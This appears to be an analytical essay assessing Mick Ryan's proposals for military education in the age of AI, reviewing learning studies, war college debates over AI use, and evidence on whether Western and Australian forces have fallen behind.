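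These results are consistent once we account for study time. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same period to study, and AI made that period more productive. Outside the laboratory, people can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026), a study by two researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill, reports that college students' time on maths problems that AI can easily solve fell by 26.9% over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The drop disappeared when someone supervised the work. On supervised questions testing what students had retained, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25%. The study was observational, so these changes may have other causes. An officer with a family and 200 pages to read by morning is in much the same position as those students.

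The instructor's assistant also has problems. The education think tank FutureEd reported on a draft paper, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", about a 2025 trial with 193 Turkish teachers and more than 2,800 students. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish study, suspects that teachers let AI produce their lesson plans and homework with very little interaction, instead of using it to improve their own.

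None of these trials tested officers. *Integration Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Military Training* (Martins, 2026) surveyed first-year cadets at the Portuguese Military Academy, but a questionnaire can't show how much they learned.

### "All AI", the middle way and flabby thinking

Military educators now disagree about how much to worry about this. In April 2025 Lacey, who holds a chair in war studies, announced that he was abolishing written assessments because students would use AI for them whatever the rules were. Students would still write, but they would hand in their prompts so that he could follow their reasoning. He would halve his seminars to seven or eight people, give students a custom chatbot for each topic, and use discussion to find out who had mastered the topic.

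This is close to the second part of Ryan's plan, and Lacey's classroom shows that one enthusiastic teacher can build much of it with commercial products. Lacey's evidence that it works is weaker. He fed 30 old student papers to an AI, which gave each the same grade he had, but he doesn't give the spread of grades, and agreement would have been easy if nearly all were Bs. A student also used AI to predict all four of Lacey's oral exam questions, but that may be as much because the questions were predictable as because the software was good.

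Woessner replied in October 2025 with a "middle way", in which students would use AI and study its flaws but also pass regular checkpoints without it, such as oral exams and handwritten papers. He compared this to learning arithmetic before using a calculator. At the US Army War College, he had seen students readily question their classmates but show a strange deference to AI. His proposal supports Ryan's call for informed users and adds a method for developing them, which is to put the same ethical dilemma to several AI systems and ask why their answers differ. It is also an argument against a constant AI learning partner, because officers would have to show what they can do without one.

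An oral exam can show that officers know the material themselves, but not that a machine couldn't match their knowledge. When the US Army War College gave commercial AI models its oral exam, no faculty member failed any of them.

Lacey rejected the middle way the following month in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). War college students are about 40, he argued, and already know how to read, write and distrust a chatbot. After about four hours of AI instruction, his own students were building agents to critique their plans and argue with them in the manner of Henry Kissinger. If four hours is enough, Ryan's fourth subject looks excessive, at least for teaching officers to use the tools. Lacey wanted AI to teach the basics for two hours each morning, which would leave the rest of the day for history, wargames and research and solve Ryan's problem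 of what to drop.

Lacey supports the time saving with evidence from a private school in Texas and a Harvard physics trial in which, he says, students with AI tutors learned twice as much in half the time. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) says the Harvard tutor used specially engineered prompts rich in course content. Lacey's custom chatbots are closer to that tutor than plain ChatGPT is, but most questions about strategy, unlike physics problems, don't have right answers. His argument from age is also shaky, because the people who got worse at fractions in the experiments by Liu and colleagues were adults. However, their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a colonel who wants to pass.

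In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Devine and Graham (2026) doubt that motivation can be taken for granted. The two US Army officers, one an instructor and the other a recent graduate, say that officers increasingly submit essays and even theses written by AI, and that some spend longer deceiving detection software than composing their own thoughts. They concede that hard evidence is limited. Their remedies include lighter reading loads, AI companions, and practice both with and without AI. If they are right about the cheating, it is a serious problem for Ryan's 2020 design, which relies heavily on unsupervised self-study.

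Reformers also disagree about the laboratory idea. Benjamin Jensen, whose work Ryan drew on in 2018, now wants military schools to be "battle labs" for AI. In CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, he calls for investment in computing and in ways to collect the data these labs produce. Lacey likes the aim but objects that students who spend a year on narrow research won't acquire the broad knowledge they need. Devine and Graham fear the labs would create a small elite and leave the wider force unprepared. Ryan wanted both AI literacy for everyone and experiments by the well educated, but never said how a school should divide its time between them.

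In *AI and Critical Thinking*, published on Ryan's own website in February 2026, Frank Hoffman (2026) warned that today's undergraduates may become officers with "flabby thinking" because they leaned on AI throughout their education. Hoffman, who had coined "System 3", still expects well-prepared officers with AI to outperform those without it, and thinks a good language model could challenge groupthink in a headquarters. He admits that the research he cites on critical thinking is inconclusive. The trials with students and adults give him somewhat better support, though they measured maths and reading over short periods, not military judgement over a career. If he is right, the problem is awkward for Ryan, because his schools will have to repair habits formed before officers arrive.

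David Guthrie, writing in The Cove in 2026, has the same worry about headquarters. He fears that officers who let AI frame problems and generate options will become "validators rather than thinkers". This could easily happen to Ryan's informed user, whose duties include quality assurance. Guthrie proposes training people to look for evidence against the software's output, which again requires them to know the subject.

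Lacey and Hoffman are partly talking about different people, since Lacey's students, unlike Hoffman's future officers, learned to write long before chatbots existed. Ryan's system was meant to cover a whole career, so it could treat the two groups differently. Cadets could do much of their work unaided, and colonels could use whatever tools they like between Woessner's checkpoints. A college that adopted this arrangement now would have to reconsider it in about twenty years, when today's cadets reach the war colleges.

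## Why did he warn that armed forces would fall behind, and have they?

Ryan wanted to educate officers partly to close what he called the military software gap. He took the comparison from Dima Adamsky, who wrote that armed forces have to work out the tools of war (the hardware) and anticipate how to use them (the software), and that the software is much harder. In the *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies* in September 2019, Ryan defined military software as concepts, new structures and processes, and leaders prepared to work out what their equipment is for. A force that lacks these has a software gap, even if its equipment is good.

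Such a gap is hard to see from inside or outside, because the ideas a staff has failed to have can't be counted the way tanks can. Ryan thought it led to failures of imagination, anticipation and adaptation. *The military learning deficit in the West*, his 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute, describes two attacks that illustrate this. In 2023, attackers hit a Russian A-50 early-warning aircraft on the ground near Minsk, 200 kilometres from the Ukrainian front, where the Russians had not imagined an attack. In March 2026 the US Air Force lost its own equivalent, an E-3, parked in the open at a Saudi base about 700 kilometres from Iran. The Americans had had years to adapt to the threat, and the quality of the aircraft had nothing to do with either loss.

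A gap nobody can see beforehand is easy to diagnose after any defeat, which weakens the idea. Ryan's 2019 forecast is also hard to test. He wrote that "in as little as a decade" it might be impossible to gain an advantage at most levels of the military without some form of AI. Nobody can show the forecast to be wrong before 2029, and the words "may" and "as little as" would make that difficult for some time afterward.

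### What he found in the army's schools

Ryan expected the obstacles to be mostly human: a culture that sees armies as purely human institutions, career structures, and curricula that change slowly. He and a small team had already reviewed the army's schools in 2016, in less than three months.

Ryan (2016) concluded in *The Ryan Review* that nobody had joined the parts of the training system together, though the system itself wasn't broken. Investment in intellect had "waned", partly because individuals and commanders had stopped treating professional education as their own responsibility. The schools were the main readers of doctrine, and fighting units had little use for it. The army could easily show that a soldier had learned a task but struggled to record whether he had learned to think critically.

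He found no evidence that soldiers lacked imagination. The army encouraged ideas from below, but mostly for short- and medium-term improvements to equipment. This fairly describes what he called the software gap three years later.

According to The Cove, the army's main doctrine manual listed seven facets of army culture, and intellect was not one of them. The army responded in 2017 with a ten-page education strategy. A year later Ryan wanted to go further and have the most strategic thinkers embraced as "a new military elite".

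The 2016 review was an insider's judgement. Ryan admitted that the advice his team received varied in quality and was not always based on evidence. But researchers from outside the army heard some of the same complaints four years later.

### What officers thought about working with machines

For *From Tools to Teammates* (2021), Neads, Galbreath and Farrell interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian about automation in command. They chose people from units, brigades and higher headquarters to compare views across the army. Ryan was one of the interviewees, and the army's research centre paid for the study.

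The officers liked the prospect of more mass. In one army concept, robots would help an infantry company of about 100 soldiers do the work of a present-day battlegroup. But the robots would take over fighting at close quarters on foot, the work in which the army takes most pride. One officer said the army "sees technology as something you've got to carry on your back". When the army tried out an armoured carrier that could drive without a crew, the colonel involved hoped it would broaden people's thinking. Yet the advertised benefit was two free seats, so that eight infantry soldiers could get out instead of six. This is a strong example of Ryan's concern that armed forces would use new hardware for old ideas.

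Many officers doubted that they could trust software they didn't understand. Earlier digital systems had added to their doubts by tending to centralise command and enlarge headquarters. One officer had trouble finding a clear week to train staff on the existing battle-management software. Some thought the army's culture bordered on anti-intellectual.

Their views on schooling are a problem for Ryan's argument. They thought career courses influenced junior officers but did little to change how senior ones commanded. Officers learned how to command by experience, and regarded the later courses as a chance to broaden themselves and meet people. If so, majors who study a new subject at staff college might be better informed but still command the way their brigadiers do.

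Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023), in *Evolving towards military innovation*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same interviews. Scholars usually say that armies resist change until a threat, a politician or a determined maverick forces it on them. Neads and his co-authors argued that officers can also debate their way to a consensus and innovate in small steps. Enthusiasts and sceptics in the Australian Army disagreed about whether AI would work but broadly agreed on what it should achieve, such as faster operations. Both camps drew on the same experience of digital systems, and the British and American armies were moving in a similar direction. One small step was a contract with Microsoft, announced in 2021, for software to turn radio speech into text. It addressed a known weakness, because units in close combat still relied on voice radio.

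If this is right, the army can start to change without a disaster, and to that extent Ryan's alarm is overdone. But the interviews date from 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before ChatGPT, and agreement about a direction is little evidence of how fast an army will move. An army that builds on what it already does may also fail to notice when it should stop doing it. In 2026 Ryan borrowed a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön between single-loop learning, which corrects errors within an existing framework, and double-loop learning, which questions the framework. Transcribing a headquarters' radio traffic is single-loop learning, whereas double-loop learning would include asking whether a headquarters that transmits so much can survive. Ryan thought armies were bad at double-loop learning.

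The disagreement is largely about pace. Ryan says that drone units in Ukraine often update their software daily and that unit tactics change every week or two. Western forces take years to buy equipment and decades to revise doctrine. Gradual change by consensus is good enough against an opponent who also changes gradually.

### Using AI to adapt faster

In early 2025, soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Ryan gave a speech at the Australian National University about how armed forces could adapt faster. He described adaptation as a cycle in which a force watches its surroundings, judges what will work, changes what it does, shares the lesson and measures the result.

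Suppose a platoon's drones start falling out of the sky. The soldiers suspect jamming, switch to another frequency, tell their battalion and count how many drones come back. The platoon can do most of this without AI. But software that reads reports from 200 platoons might find that all the lost drones used the same frequency, and warn the units that haven't lost any yet.

Ryan proposed that military institutions invest in five elements:

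- a culture in which leaders encourage adaptation and define which failures they will accept, and which they won't, such as needless civilian deaths;
- a "virtual arms room" of AI tools, from very simple ones for tired and hungry soldiers to wargaming aids for strategists;
- knowledge of where useful data is kept, with soldiers perhaps checking their data each morning when they clean their weapons;
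- measures of whether adaptation is working;
- simpler processes and possibly fewer committees, so that lessons from the front influence strategy, procurement and promotion.

His earlier essays offered no way to tell whether an investment in thinking had worked, so the measures are a welcome addition. But the only proven measure he named was winning battles more often, which he called crude and which an army at peace can't use.

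His evidence came largely from Ukraine. He cited Oleksandra Molloy's finding that innovation cycles there take between a week and about three months. Ukraine had combined civilian and military sensors, and Russia had learned to jam Western precision weapons. These examples show that fast adaptation matters, but they don't show that AI speeds it up.

Ryan's 2026 paper offers more relevant evidence. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and has gathered two million hours of it since 2022. Developers use the video to train models on which tactics and weapons work. Ryan reported that, as a practical result of this kind of investment, AI guidance had raised the effectiveness of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to 80%. That gain is impressive, but it comes from AI steering drones rather than helping an army learn. Ryan gave no example of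 a lesson anyone had drawn from OCHI's archive.

Ryan also listed what could go wrong. People might not use the tools because they distrusted them or found them too complicated. Programs that support learning might get low priority for funding, as training and education often had. Damage or an enemy might also corrupt the data or the AI. He thought the worst case was an enemy doing so undetected, so that a force went on confidently learning the wrong lessons. He recommended doing something similar to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea through "counter-adaptation", which included corrupting the sources from which they learn.

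### When the force with AI misses the warning

Ryan also warned about Israel's use of an AI tool called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to generate hundreds of additional targets in Gaza. He said there were unlikely to be enough people to check so many targets so quickly, which increased the risk to civilians. He also reported critics' claim that the focus on AI was one reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. They said Israel ignored human analysts' warnings of the attack because the algorithms had not produced the same warning.

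This complicates the idea of falling behind, since Israel was well ahead of most countries in military AI. In 2026 Ryan blamed the surprise on a lack of humility, but praised the Israeli forces for quickly approving AI tools afterwards, calling it a case where "crisis produced acceleration rather than inertia". But if the critics are right that the lesson of 7 October was to listen to the analysts, buying more software doesn't show that anyone learned it.

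### Have they fallen behind?

Ryan thinks armed forces have fallen behind, and his best evidence concerns defence against drones. By late 2024 Ukraine was shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones with small interceptor drones that cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each. A Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000, while a single Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, more than 80 times that. Ukraine offered to share what it knew, but the Pentagon's first reported inquiry about buying the interceptor drones came in March 2026, when the United States was already at war with Iran and US air defences could not stop all of Iran's Shaheds. Ryan puts the delay at more than 18 months, though counting from late 2024 it is nearer 15 to 17.

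Australia had done less. It had no dedicated counter-drone units at operational scale and no published doctrine for them. Australian soldiers training Ukrainian recruits in Britain were learning about drone warfare from their students, but the defence force had no systematic way to turn those lessons into doctrine or purchases. That is a software gap in almost exactly the sense Ryan meant in 2019. However, it only modestly supports his forecast about AI, because the interceptors' main advantage is their low cost, even if radar-linked systems can launch them automatically.

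The two countries differ on AI. The United States has supported Ukraine with Maven, a system built by the data company Palantir that combines intelligence from drones, satellites and other sources and proposes targets. Maven went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in the first ten months of that support. The Pentagon launched an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in December 2024, and the Marine Corps formalised its AI plan in September 2025. Ryan says most American military AI work in 2025 went into decision support, intelligence, maintenance and training. Some American officers were also practising with AI at their war colleges, through Lacey's custom chatbots and the Army War College's trial of Donovan.

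According to Ryan, Australia had watched other countries use AI to learn from battle but had not copied them. He was still urging its defence force to adopt software that could sift reports from Ukraine and Iran for useful lessons. He calls for AI literacy at almost every rank, but doesn't say how many staff in either country have AI tools or know how to use them. New plans and offices are weak evidence that a captain in a brigade headquarters can spot a bad answer from an AI tool.

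There is also reason to discount Ryan's verdict a little, since he is assessing his own warning. His examples of fast learners, Ukraine and Israel, were at war, which gave them a strong reason to hurry. A fairer comparison for Australia would be another force at peace, above all China's. Ryan says that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons quickly, but in his 2025 speech he also described a Russian army that punishes people for reporting failure. He is also inconsistent about money. He says the learning deficit is "not a resource problem", but reports that cost-cutting reduced the army's funding for innovation and that inflation has cut the defence budget's purchasing power by more than 7% since 2020.

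Even with these reservations, the warning looks right about drones and Australia. It looks only half right about American AI, where the tools exist but there are doubts about how people use them.

But the failure Ryan describes in 2026 differs somewhat from the one he predicted. In 2019 he feared that forces would lack the ideas to use new technology. With the interceptors, the idea was public, tested and on offer from a friendly government, and he blames a lack of "institutional willingness" to act on it. Better-educated officers might recognise the interceptors' value sooner, but they would still need a budget and a superior's agreement to buy them. Accordingly, Ryan now wants politicians to intervene. He calls changing how the defence force chooses and promotes its leaders the most important single reform, and includes one paragraph on military education under that heading.
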